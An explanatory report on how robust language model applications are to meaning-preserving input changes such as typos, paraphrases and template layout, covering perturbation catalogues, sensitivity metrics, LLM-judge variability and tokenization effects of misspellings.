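# Robustness of language model applications: which changes to the input matter most

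## What does robustness mean for a language model application?

A language model is a program that reads text and writes text in reply. A language model application is a product that a developer builds around such a model, such as a support chat on a shop's website or a tool that summarises medical notes. The application is robust if its answers stay equally good when the input changes in ways that should not matter. For example, a customer who misspells "refund" should get the same decision as one who spells it correctly.

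Researchers have no single agreed definition of robustness. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, requires only that a system keep performing equally well when conditions vary, which covers almost anything. Kumar and Mishra (2025) complain in *Robustness in Large Language Models* that studies define the term differently, which makes results hard to compare. They formally define it as whether a model's output f(x) remains stable or correct when the input x is changed by some perturbation δ. Stability and correctness are different requirements, since a support chatbot that refuses every refund is stable but wrong for every customer entitled to one.

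A perturbation is a deliberate change that a tester makes to a model's input to see whether the output changes. It is meaning-preserving if the task and its correct answer stay the same. *Brittlebench*, a robustness benchmark from Meta (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), treats an edit as meaning-preserving if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information the model needs to reach it, even if the wording changes a great deal.

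A language model reads text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. "Kettle" may be a single token, while "kettel" breaks into two or three rare ones. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a paper from IBM Research, bases a catalogue of perturbations on this difference between what a person sees and what a model receives. In the extreme case, the tester replaces a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, which changes the tokens without visibly changing the text. Tokenization is a plausible explanation of why edits that look harmless can make a model's answers worse, but Tran does not claim to have shown which property of the edited text is responsible. In one of the paper's examples, the answer went wrong although the number of tokens stayed the same.

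The text that reaches the model comes from several places. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes in its developer documentation between fixed content, which stays the same across requests, and variable content, which changes. A prompt template is the fixed text that a developer wraps around each request, such as instructions, examples and output rules, with gaps for the variable parts. Anthropic's one-line example is an instruction to translate a text from English to Spanish, with a placeholder for the text. The user input is the part of the prompt that the person using the application writes.

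### One request, changed six ways

In a support chat for an online shop, for example, the template might tell the model that today is 20 March, that customers may return faulty goods within 30 days of delivery, and that answers must not exceed 60 words. The customer's message follows the template.

| Change | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | My kettle arrived broken on 3 March. Can I return it for a refund? |
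| Typo | My kettel arrived brokne on 3 March. Can I retrun it for a refund? |
| Synonym | My kettle arrived damaged on 3 March. Can I return it for a refund? |
| Paraphrase | The kettle you delivered on 3 March was already broken when I opened the box. Could I send it back and have my money returned? |
| Layout | The original message, but the template's rules stand in a bulleted list instead of a paragraph |
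| Reordered instructions | The original message, but the 60-word limit comes before the returns rule instead of after it |
| Translation | Mi hervidor llegó roto el 3 de marzo. ¿Puedo devolverlo y recibir un reembolso? |

The right answer in every row is "yes, until 2 April". The customer never sees the new layout or order, because those edits change only the template.

Translating a message into Spanish should change the language of the reply but not the decision. Kumar and Mishra classify input in other languages as distribution shift, meaning text unlike the text the model learned from, and treat it separately from rewording. Researchers who list "translation" as a perturbation may instead mean translating a message into another language and back, which produces an English paraphrase. Tran describes a perturbation of that kind, but none that leaves the message in Spanish.

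### Who causes the change

Most catalogues sort perturbations by whether they alter characters, words, sentences or layout. An application's operator also needs to know who would cause each change, because that determines how often it happens and how many requests it affects.

Users make typos, choose their own words, and write in their own language. *Multipurpose Intelligent Process Automation via Conversational Assistant* (2020), which describes a German tutoring assistant that predates current chatbots, lists misspellings among the most frequent problems in user input. People type quickly and put letters in the wrong order. The assistant's search tolerated at most two wrong characters per word, so it missed a student's "Differnezialrechnung" for "Differentialrechnung" (differential calculus). The software is out of date, but there is no reason to think that people now type more carefully.

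Developers decide the template's wording, its format and the order of its parts, and they also make typos. *PromptSet* (2024) is a dataset of prompts that programmers wrote. A spelling checker flagged 16,989 likely errors in its English prompts, excluding capitalised words and words with underscores. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found that only 33% to 40% were real mistakes. From that sample, they estimated about one typo for every eight prompts. Many prompts also ended in stray spaces or line breaks. The typo estimate comes from a small sample, but it is enough to show that developers as well as users can introduce typos.

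Other systems also add text to the prompt. Many applications fetch documents and insert them (retrieval-augmented generation), or let the model call outside tools, which adds a description of each tool and the text of each result. Users don't control this text, and the developer may not either. It can change because a scanner misreads a word, a word processor turns straight quotation marks into curly ones, or a supplier rewrites a tool description.

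Suppose the shop handles 10,000 chats a day and one in ten contains a misspelling. Misspellings can then affect at most 1,000 chats a day, while a careless line break in the template can affect all 10,000 every day until someone removes it. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the same reason for perturbing instructions instead of the items they apply to, because one bad prompt can spoil the answers to many clean items. But a developer edits a template only occasionally and can test the new version before release, whereas users send new variations all day that nobody can test in advance. Changes from other systems fall in between, since one altered document affects every request that retrieves it and may arrive without a release.

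### Where the definition stops

Some small edits do change the task. If the customer's slip turns 3 March into 3 February, the 30 days have run out and the right answer is no. In a pharmacy's chat, one extra zero turns 5 mg into 50 mg. An application that answers differently in these cases is working properly. Rewriting 3 March as 2026-03-03, by contrast, would preserve the meaning. Romanou and colleagues found that ordinary-looking edits can also change the meaning in less obvious ways. Splitting or altering the phrase "greater than" can break the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" can make a relation between two quantities ambiguous. For the same reason, they prevent their typo generator from changing equations.

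This report treats vague requests as a separate problem from robustness. The request "It's broken, help" leaves out the date and the product, and making the application more stable won't supply them. *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (2026) examined first prompts from students who had asked a model to write code and got incorrect code back. The prompts left out things the model needed, such as the required inputs, the names of the arguments or the type of result, and these omissions tended to occur together. The remedy is for the application to ask a follow-up question. Kumar and Mishra count "incomplete information" as part of robustness, but separating it is useful because a tester can't check that an answer stayed right if the request never determined a right answer.

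Deliberate attacks are a security matter. NIST lists "secure and resilient" as a separate characteristic of trustworthy AI and includes adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to cause errors, among the common security concerns. An attacker keeps trying until something breaks, so how an application handles customers' accidental typos is a poor predictor of how it will handle an attack. Character changes can belong to either category. Tran counts look-alike letters as ordinary perturbations because the text still reads the same and carries no extra instruction, but excludes invisible characters that hide a command in the prompt.

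### From test suites to catalogues

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts a method from software engineering, where testers often treat a program as a closed box and check only its inputs and outputs. Its tool, CheckList, has three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as swapping two neighbouring letters or replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding an insult to the complaint must not make the system rate it as more positive.

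A tester needs both invariance tests and directional tests, because a system that ignored its input would pass every invariance test. In the shop's chat, the misspelled "retrun" is an invariance test and the changed delivery date is a directional one. Both kinds only compare two outputs, so a team can run them on customer messages that nobody has labelled with correct answers. A team that ran a commercial system for rating the sentiment of text found new bugs with CheckList, even though it had already tested the system extensively.

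*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) scaled the idea up to 20 general and 60 task-specific changes to characters, words and sentences, covering 12 language tasks. People rated each kind of change for plausibility and grammar. The toolkit also separates transformations, which change the text without using the model, from attacks, which use the model's scores to find an edit that makes it fail. The distinction still matters when reading results, because those from attacks are close to the worst case, while those from transformations are nearer to the average.

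Developers had trained most systems of that period for one task each, so researchers had no prompt template to perturb, only the item itself. General models that take instructions made it possible to test the prompt as well. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) reused older material, drawing 16 of its 21 datasets from TextFlint. PromptRobust perturbed the instructions. Zhu and colleagues write the input as a pair [P, x], the prompt P followed by the item x, and search for a change to P that produces as much error as possible across a whole dataset. They meant the 4,788 altered prompts to represent ordinary users' mistakes, and at least 85% of the people they asked found the prompts acceptable. But a search for maximum error does not select typical mistakes. One of the methods adds "and true is true" five times to the end of the prompt, which few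 users would do. An overlapping team, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), then published *PromptBench*, a software library that combines such prompt attacks with tools for loading models and building prompts, so that other researchers could run the tests themselves.

By 2026 there were so many tools that the same name could refer to different perturbations. For example, "typos" in CheckList means swapping one character with its neighbour, while under Brittlebench's default settings it means giving every word a 50% chance of getting a typo. Tran designed the open-source tool perturber to give each perturbation a fixed definition. It applies one named change per call, and doesn't run the model under test or compute an accuracy score. Two teams that use the same perturbation with the same settings can therefore make the same edit, except when the perturbation relies on a language model to do the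 rewriting.

The catalogue has 68 perturbations in 11 families. Tran marks 60 of them as in scope because they are natural changes that a real user could produce and that preserve the input's meaning. Tran flags the other eight because they inject hidden instructions or otherwise change the task. Tran groups the families by the kind of text they alter. The last column lists likely causes, based on where such text enters an application.

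| Family | Entries in scope | Example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1 | Text unchanged, for comparison | None |
| Word level | 15 | "don't" becomes "dont" | Users, sometimes developers |
| Character | 11 | The whole text in capitals | Users |
| Formatting | 6 | A numbered list becomes a list with dashes | Developers, retrieved documents |
| Schema | 6 | The fields in a formal description of the output change places | Developers, tool descriptions |
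| Normalization | 6 | Straight quotation marks become curly | Retrieved documents, pasted text |
| Padding | 3 | Blank lines before and after the text | Developers, pasted text |
| Context | 1 | An opening phrase that stresses urgency | Users |
| Paraphrasing | 9 | A casual question in legal language | Users |
| Reasoning | 2 | The same request with a double negative | Users |
| Adversarial | 0 | A command in invisible characters | Attackers |

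The number of entries in a family doesn't reflect how often such changes occur. Twenty-six of the catalogue's 60 entries alter words or characters, and some of those edits are unlikely to occur naturally. Few customers drop half their vowels or insert a control character that makes the message display backwards. None of the 60 shuffles retrieved documents or the worked examples in a template, though the order of both can change unintentionally in a running application. A team that worked through the whole catalogue would still have to write its own tests for those changes and for customers who write in Spanish.

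## How is sensitivity measured, and can the measurement exaggerate it?

A robustness test produces a grid of right and wrong answers. Each row is an item (a question with a known answer), and each column is a version of the prompt. Researchers can reduce this grid to a single number in several ways, and their choice can make the same model look steady or fragile. Suppose the online shop tests its support chat on four customer questions, first with the original prompt and then with typos, a paraphrase and a new layout. In this invented result, 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

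| Question | Original | Typos | Paraphrase | New layout | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 56% |

The accuracy drop is the accuracy on the original inputs minus the accuracy on the perturbed ones, in percentage points. Each change here lowers accuracy by 25 points. The spread is the gap between the best and worst accuracy over a set of equivalent prompts. It is also 25 points here, because the original was the best version. The two measures differ when a perturbation improves accuracy. If the chat had answered all four questions correctly after the paraphrase, the paraphrase's accuracy drop would be minus 25 points and the spread would be 50.

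The spread can only grow as a tester tries more prompts, since a new prompt can widen the gap between the best and worst accuracy but can't narrow it. A spread over 100 prompts is therefore not comparable with a spread over five. The standard deviation, which measures how far the accuracies typically lie from their mean, does not tend to grow with the number of prompts. In the example it is about 11 points.

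Using the worst of several performance drops as the measure also makes a model look more sensitive. Brittlebench does this for each group of perturbations. For Claude Opus 4.5, it gives a drop of 6.5 points for word-level edits, which comes from the most damaging of six edits. The average drop across the six is 3.2 points, which better describes the effect of a typical edit.

### Flips behind a steady average

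In the grid, accuracy is 50% with either the typos or the paraphrase, but the typos make the application miss question 3 and the paraphrase makes it miss question 2. A flip is an item whose answer changes from right to wrong, or wrong to right, under a perturbation. Moving from the typo version to the paraphrase flips two of the four answers without changing the accuracy.

Changed answers can cancel out in real tests too. Tran tried a perturbation called "confusable words", which replaces a word with one people often confuse with it, such as "their" with "there". Its net effect on accuracy was close to zero for every model, yet about 50 answers changed on each, which suggests that roughly 25 went from right to wrong and roughly 25 from wrong to right. These changes don't show up in the average, but customers whose answers became wrong are still worse off.

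Counting flips between right and wrong answers still misses a switch from one wrong answer to another, as Romanou and colleagues point out about their own scores. For example, if the shop's return period is 30 days and its chat answers 14 days to the original question but 60 days to the same question with a typo, the change doesn't count as a flip because both answers are wrong.

### Does the best model stay the best?

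A team that is choosing between models may care less about the drop itself than about whether the ranking survives. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of the same K models. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (K × (K² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Suppose a team ranks four models under two prompts, and the middle two swap places. The models' ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

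The rank correlation ρ does not depend on how far apart the models' accuracies are. Two models with accuracies of 80.1% and 80.0% can swap places because of a few flipped answers, and ρ falls by as much as if they had been ten points apart. If every model lost 20 points, ρ would still be 1. Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation changed the order of six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in 63% of cases. However, the average correlation stayed above 0.8 for 13 of the 15 perturbations when the prompt contained no worked examples, so most of the reordering was modest.

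### How much of the variation comes from the prompt?

An application may get a question wrong because the question is hard or because it happened to get a bad version of the prompt. In the grid, question 4 is hard, since the application fails it every time. Whether it gets questions 2 and 3 right depends on the version of the prompt. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the grid into two parts, one for each cause.

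When every answer is either 0 or 1, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. It is zero if all the answers are right or all are wrong, and it peaks at 0.25 when half are right. For the grid above, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Nine of the 16 answers are right, so p is 0.5625 and the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246.
2. Within the four rows, the variances are 0, 0.1875, 0.25 and 0.
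3. Their average is 0.109. This is the prompt part, because within a row only the prompt changes.
4. The remaining 0.137 is the item part. It equals the variance of the four rows' shares (1.00, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.00).

With Y for correctness, D for the item and P for the prompt, the general formula is:

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term is the item part and the second is the prompt part. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total. In this example it is 0.109 / 0.246 = 0.44, so 44% of the variance in correctness comes from changing the prompt rather than the question. To score a model on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), Romanou and colleagues add up the prompt parts, add up the totals, and divide the first sum by the second, so benchmarks with more variance weigh more.

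The brittleness score is the prompt's share of the total variance, so it can be high even when an application rarely fails. Suppose another application answers 98 of 100 questions correctly under every prompt and each of the other two correctly under half of the prompts. The total variance is only 0.0099, the prompt part is 0.005, and the brittleness score is 0.51. This application looks more brittle than the one in the grid, although its average accuracy is 99%. Romanou and colleagues make the related point that when many models have reached a similar level on a benchmark, the remaining differences come increasingly from the prompt. Reports should therefore give the accuracy alongside the brittleness score.

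The prompt part also depends on which perturbations a tester picks, because harsher edits automatically raise it. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat their scores as comparable between models within their own set of perturbations, not as a fixed property of a model.

### When nothing changes except the run

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Developers can reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, to zero. Some variation can remain, partly because of how providers' servers group and round their calculations. If question 3 failed twice in the grid by chance, the calculation above would still count those failures as an effect of the prompt.

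The full decomposition has a third term for variation between runs. Estimating it requires running every prompt several times, but Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once. They therefore call their prompt term an upper bound on the effect of the perturbations.

A repeat-run baseline measures how much outputs differ when the tester runs the identical prompt twice. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) included one in their tests at ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes. Their tasks include summarising support cases, which has no single right answer, so they can't just count how often the answer flips. Instead, they calculate a robustness score in two stages.

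First, an LLM judge, meaning a language model that marks or compares outputs, rates how similar the answers to the original and the perturbed prompt are in content. It uses a scale from 1 to 3, where 3 means that there is no meaningful difference. The content delta is the share of pairs below 3. Second, for those pairs only, the team compares the quality of the two answers, for example how complete they are and whether they stick to the facts in the case. The quality delta is the share of these pairs in which at least one quality rating changed. The score is then:

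score = 1 − (content delta × quality delta)

In the team's example, 50 of 100 pairs differ in content, and 15 of those 50 also differ in quality. The score is 1 − (50/100 × 15/50) = 0.85. The 50s cancel, so the score is 1 minus the share of pairs that differ in both content and quality.

The score falls whether quality improves or declines. A new layout that made every summary more complete would lower it as much as one that ruined every summary. This suits a company that wants predictable output, but a low score is not evidence that the output got worse. Question-answering tasks also have more chances to register a change than summarization tasks, because answers get five quality ratings and summaries get two.

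Bogavelli and colleagues ran 11 models at temperature zero, with a fixed random seed wherever the model allowed it. Even with identical prompts, the average score was 94.32 out of 100. Small edits to the text, such as changed punctuation or spelling, lowered it to 85.51. That is more than 14 points below 100, but only about nine below the identical-prompt baseline. A test without that baseline would wrongly attribute more than a third of the 14-point loss to the edits.

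### Did the edit keep the meaning?

An accuracy drop shows a weakness in a model only if the edit left the task unchanged. Two teams checked this for their own edits and got results that seem to conflict. Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8% of the edits they examined left the task unchanged, while Tran reports a rate of 74% for word-level edits.

Romanou and colleagues examined the four perturbations most likely to do damage: typos, merged words, split words, and the deletion of short function words such as "the". GPT-5 checked 2,400 pairs of original and perturbed questions against the team's definition, which requires only that the same correct answer still follows, and found five failures. Three experts labelled a smaller sample by the same criterion and agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of it.

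Tran asked a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, the broader question of whether the two texts mean the same thing. With the function words removed, the shop customer's message might read "kettle arrived broken 3 March. return refund?" This passes the first test because it still contains everything needed to reach the right answer. A strict reader could say it fails the second test, because a polite question has become a fragment.

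The edits and the material differ too. Tran's word-level edits include confusable words, which put a valid but wrong word into the sentence. All of Tran's rates come from just six input texts, and Tran presents the rates as a demonstration of the method. The 0.74 is therefore too uncertain to compare with the result of a check of 2,400 cases.

Romanou and colleagues' criterion is the right one for accuracy drops, because accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer stays the same. If five of 2,400 edits broke the question, broken questions explain about 0.2 points of an average drop, a small part of a drop of several points. Tran's question fits better for summaries and other free text, which have no single correct answer.

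Both teams also tested their judges. Tran included perturbations that change the content, and Llama accepted only 15% of those as equivalent, compared with 67% of the edits meant to preserve the meaning. Tran also worried that a judge might accept texts because they look nearly alike, and so measured how much of each text had changed. This measure had a correlation of −0.37 with the judge's verdicts. Tran treats the two as nearly independent, which understates a correlation of that size.

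To check GPT-4o's paraphrases, Romanou and colleagues had three experts rate them from 1 to 5. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers had mixed in some deliberately bad paraphrases to make sure the raters used the whole scale.

### Is the fault in the scoring?

All the measures so far depend on the marks in the grid being correct. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the marks are wrong in many studies, and that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers.

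Many test programs use rule-based scoring. On a multiple-choice question, the program may take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without having the model write one. On an open question, the program searches the response for an expected form, so it can mark a correct answer wrong because a new prompt template changed the phrasing. An LLM judge instead receives the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and checks whether the response matches the correct answer.

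Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks. They kept the questions the same and had GPT-4o write 12 prompt templates that differed in the wording of the instructions, the option labels (letters or numbers) and the way of requesting the response.

The paper's most striking case is Gemma-2, a small open-weight model from Google, tested on the school science questions in ARC-Challenge. Under rule-based scoring, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With an LLM judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Random guessing among four options would give an accuracy of 0.25. It seems much more likely that the rule-based scoring failed to capture the model's actual answers than that a reworded instruction reduced the model to guessing.

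The rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues averaged the rank correlations between all pairs of the 12 templates. For the four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The table gives the other benchmarks. Its last column comes from a separate check in which people marked the answers of one model per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rule-based | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
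|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | No rules available | 0.81 | 88% |

MATH is the exception. Its scoring program simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. Its results were as steady as the judge's, so the problem is crude scoring rules rather than rule-based scoring in general.

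The objection is convincing for averages measured by crude rules, but weaker for individual answers. The evidence against it comes from Hua and colleagues' own human check, in which people marked answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign that templates hardly matter. But correctness changed at least once on the other 27%, and on nearly half of the GPQA questions. Automatic scoring can't have caused these changes, because people did the marking. On MATH, correctness changed on about a third of the questions even though the ranking of the models barely moved.

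Agreement across all 12 templates is a strict standard, though, because a single deviation fails it. If each answer had an independent 2.6% chance of differing from the model's usual result, 73% of the questions would pass. For GPQA, the corresponding chance is 5.3%. By this rough calculation, changing the template once changes only a few percent of answers, and some of those would probably change in a repeat run with the same template.

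The objection also covers only one kind of change. Hua and colleagues reworded templates but not the questions, so they have no evidence on typos. Romanou and colleagues tested typos, and in one analysis they left out every question for which their program could not find an answer in the output. Claude Opus 4.5's score still fell from 92.00% to 89.21% under typos, deleted function words and extra spaces when it answered without reasoning step by step, so unreadable answers can't explain that loss of 2.79 points.

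The flips Tran reports are more open to the objection that the measurement exaggerates sensitivity, because Tran scores by the probabilities of fixed options. But Tran changed only the question and kept the options identical, so the labels that caused problems for Hua and colleagues stayed the same.

Whether a correct answer in an unexpected form is a failure depends on who or what reads it. "Yes, send it back and we'll refund you" satisfies a customer, but it fails if the shop's payment software needs the word "APPROVED". A judge that marks the reply as correct in that case makes the application look more robust than it is, so pattern matching can be the fairer test when software reads the output. This reasoning doesn't justify scoring by the probabilities of options, since few applications use a model that way.

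### Judges have prompts too

An LLM judge also reads a prompt, so it may be sensitive to wording too. Hua and colleagues had two judges mark the ARC-Challenge answers, and the average accuracies nearly matched. But for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the standard deviation over the templates was 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and 0.020 when Gemini judged its own, so the choice of judge alone made the same model look four times as sensitive.

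In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) set out to measure what the judge itself contributes. They gave 25 judges 880 items spread over four tasks. In two tasks, the judge assesses a single text, either deciding whether a statement is factually correct or rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. In the other two, the judge compares two texts and chooses either the passage more relevant to a query or the better response.

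The researchers gave each item to the same judge four times, twice with each of two wordings of the instruction. One pair of wordings was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The researchers took the share of items on which the verdicts agreed across the two wordings and subtracted the share on which the verdicts agreed when the identical prompt was repeated. The difference is the change in agreement due to the rewording, after accounting for disagreement between identical runs.

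| Task | Items | Judges in the average | Change in agreement | Clearly more than 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 250 | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factual correctness | 250 | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preferred response | 130 | 20 | −0.045 | Not established |
| Relevance of a passage | 250 | 24 | −0.034 | Not established |

On coherence, rewording the instruction changed about 18 more verdicts in 100 than repeating it did. Bellibatlu and colleagues regard a change of less than 0.02 as too small to matter in practice, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results. The assessments in the last column are cautious because several judges come from the same company and probably share training data and methods. Treating the seven related models as independent would have made all four results look established.

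Much of the coherence effect comes from the five-point scale, on which a judge can easily switch from a 3 to a 4. When the researchers merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the loss shrank from 0.181 to 0.074. This matters for the ServiceNow score, which counts a one-point move on a three-point quality rating as a change.

It matters less for the finding about Gemma-2. The judge there only had to check whether a response matched a known answer, which is probably easier than rating coherence, though Bellibatlu and colleagues did not test that task. The judge's instruction also stayed the same for all 12 templates of a benchmark, so wording it differently might have moved all 12 accuracies up or down together and left the standard deviation almost unchanged.

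*JudgeSense* also shows a weakness of the repeat-run baseline. When a judge's verdicts already vary between identical runs, rewording can lower agreement only a little further, so subtracting the baseline makes the judge look insensitive to wording. The researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on the coherence task in two ways. Through a direct connection, its repeat runs agreed on 99.8% of the items, and rewording lowered agreement by 0.206. Inside an agent program that sent the items in batches, its repeat runs agreed on only 68.4%, and the measured drop from rewording was only 0.124. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore exclude from their averages any result where a judge's repeat-run agreement is below 0.90.

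They also had to withdraw an earlier version of the benchmark, whose errors could make judges look more or less sensitive than they were. One of its templates reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which inflated every judge's disagreement. In the tasks with two candidates, the correct one always came first, so a judge that always chose the first looked perfectly stable. The new version fixes both errors, but it includes no OpenAI model, and nobody outside the team has confirmed that the two instructions in each of its 40 pairs call for the same judgement.

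In a smaller study, *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose between two responses to each of 29 tasks, and repeated every comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from the one it gave most often for that comparison. Three features of the design raise that figure: the two responses were deliberately close in quality, the temperature was at its default of 1.0, and the order of the responses varied at random between trials. Some of the changes in verdict may therefore come from the order rather than from chance.

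Yagubyan then wrote a second, equivalent instruction and tried it on 10 of the tasks, with 20 trials for each judge and wording. The majority verdict changed in 25% of cases, or about five of 20 (two judges on 10 tasks each). That is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the majority in a near tie can flip by chance even over 20 trials. The study's more useful finding is that, on these close comparisons, it took 11 trials on average before the majority matched the 50-trial result with 95% probability.

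Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, define a perturbation more narrowly. They argue that a judge with a fully reworded instruction is a different measuring instrument that testers should assess separately. They therefore make only small changes to their seven judges' own prompts: typos in five important words, three extra line breaks, or synonyms for some verbs and adjectives.

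Choi and colleagues take their method from educational testing, where item response theory separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the exam. They use it to separate the quality of the text from the effect of the judge's prompt. For each version of the prompt, they group the texts by rating, calculate how much the estimated quality varies within each group, and average this over the groups. They call the judge consistent if the standard deviation of these averages across versions is less than 10% of their mean.

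A judge could meet that criterion even if a typo in the instruction made it one point stricter on every text, which many users would not accept. The groups would contain almost the same texts as before under lower labels, so the variation within them would hardly change. Teams could accept such a judge if they only rank texts, but not if they release a new version whenever the average rating is above 4.

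## How much do typos and other noise in the user's text matter?

Typos usually reduce a strong model's accuracy only slightly. In Romanou and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 lost fewer than three points to typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. But individual answers can change even when the average barely does, and someone asking whether to see a doctor relies on a single answer.

### How a model reads a misspelt word

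Most models use byte-pair encoding to cut text into tokens. The tokenizer's developers start from single characters (strictly, bytes) and repeatedly merge the pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text. The tokenizer then applies the same merges, in the same order, to whatever a user types. Common words therefore end up whole. A misspelt word contains unusual letter combinations, so the merging stops early and leaves shorter pieces.

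| Text | Tokens | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| probable | probable | Nothing |
| probable | prob + able | The split |
| probabel | prob + abel | The split and the letters |

The first two rows come from *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026). The third is an invented example, and its exact pieces would depend on the tokenizer.

The model then has to work out which word the user meant. Yang and others argue in a 2026 paper, cited by Jain and colleagues, that a model's early layers combine the tokens of a word to rebuild it. When the word is misspelled, its tokens no longer combine into the intended word, and the model has to rely on the rest of the sentence. In "Can I get a refnud for my kettle?", only "refund" makes sense. But a misspelling halfway between the drug names hydroxyzine and hydralazine could mean either, and the rest of the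 sentence may fit both.

A typo can hurt performance both through the wrong letters and through the way they change the tokenizer's split. Retokenization helps separate the two effects because it changes the split but keeps every letter. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly retokenized the prompts of 20 benchmarks and gave them to three small open-weight models. Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its original performance, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. With the text split into single characters, these figures fell to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. The model with the best original scores also lost the least. Since the experiment retokenized the whole prompt, the split caused by one typo should reduce performance far less.

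Zheng and colleagues also found that models treat oddly split text as if it contained spelling mistakes. Models that had not been trained to follow instructions copied these apparent mistakes and produced replies such as "I aam glade tio hear". Instruction training largely fixed this. The researchers attribute the improvement to how such training separates the user's message from the reply, so that the model no longer continues in the user's style. This may be one reason why a chatbot can answer a badly typed question in clean prose.

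Jain and colleagues tested OLMo 2 7B on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to compare the effect of typos with that of retokenization, which splits the same text into different tokens. Their typos doubled a letter or replaced it with one from a neighbouring key. They put typos only in the plain-language description of each problem, so the surrounding code still worked. The model failed more often on the retokenized prompts than on the misspelt ones. It failed least often on the original prompts, but the researchers used random sampling for those and not for the others.

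Retokenization broke the prompts into more tokens than the misspellings did, so the results don't establish that a new split is worse than a wrong letter. Jain and colleagues argue that typos must do something beyond changing the split, because otherwise the two sets of results would be closer. That argument would be stronger if both methods had fragmented the text equally. The experiment does show that a new split alone can change a small model's answers, but not how much of a typo's effect comes from the split.

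### Realistic mistakes and random corruption

Studies use the word "noise" for very different edits. The examples below are invented, except for "deed" and "inn", which come from a medical study discussed later.

| Kind of noise | Plausible in real text | Closer to random corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard slip | "retirn" for "return" | Any letter replaced by any other |
| Homophone | "the hole price" | "deed" for "did", "inn" for "in" |
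| Missing words | A dropped "the" | Half the nouns and verbs gone |
| Casing | A message all in lower case | "mY KeTtLe" |
| Spacing | Two spaces between words | Spaces inside every word |
| Scanning error | "kett1e" | Letters swapped without regard to shape |
| Speech-recognition error | "My cattle arrived broken" | Words that sound nothing like the original |

Unlike keyboard slips, homophones and speech-recognition errors usually produce a correctly spelt word. A mistaken "cattle" is split into tokens like any other word, so only the surrounding sentence shows that it is wrong. Scanning errors seldom appear in typed chat messages, but they can enter through an uploaded letter or a retrieved document.

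*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) distinguishes four basic types of typo: a replaced letter, an extra letter, a missing letter, and two neighbouring letters in the wrong order. Its generator uses each language's keyboard layout, so it produces typos that a person could make. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (2024) adds doubled letters and extra spaces. The typos in that study are realistic, but their placement isn't, because the researchers search for the ones that make the model fail.

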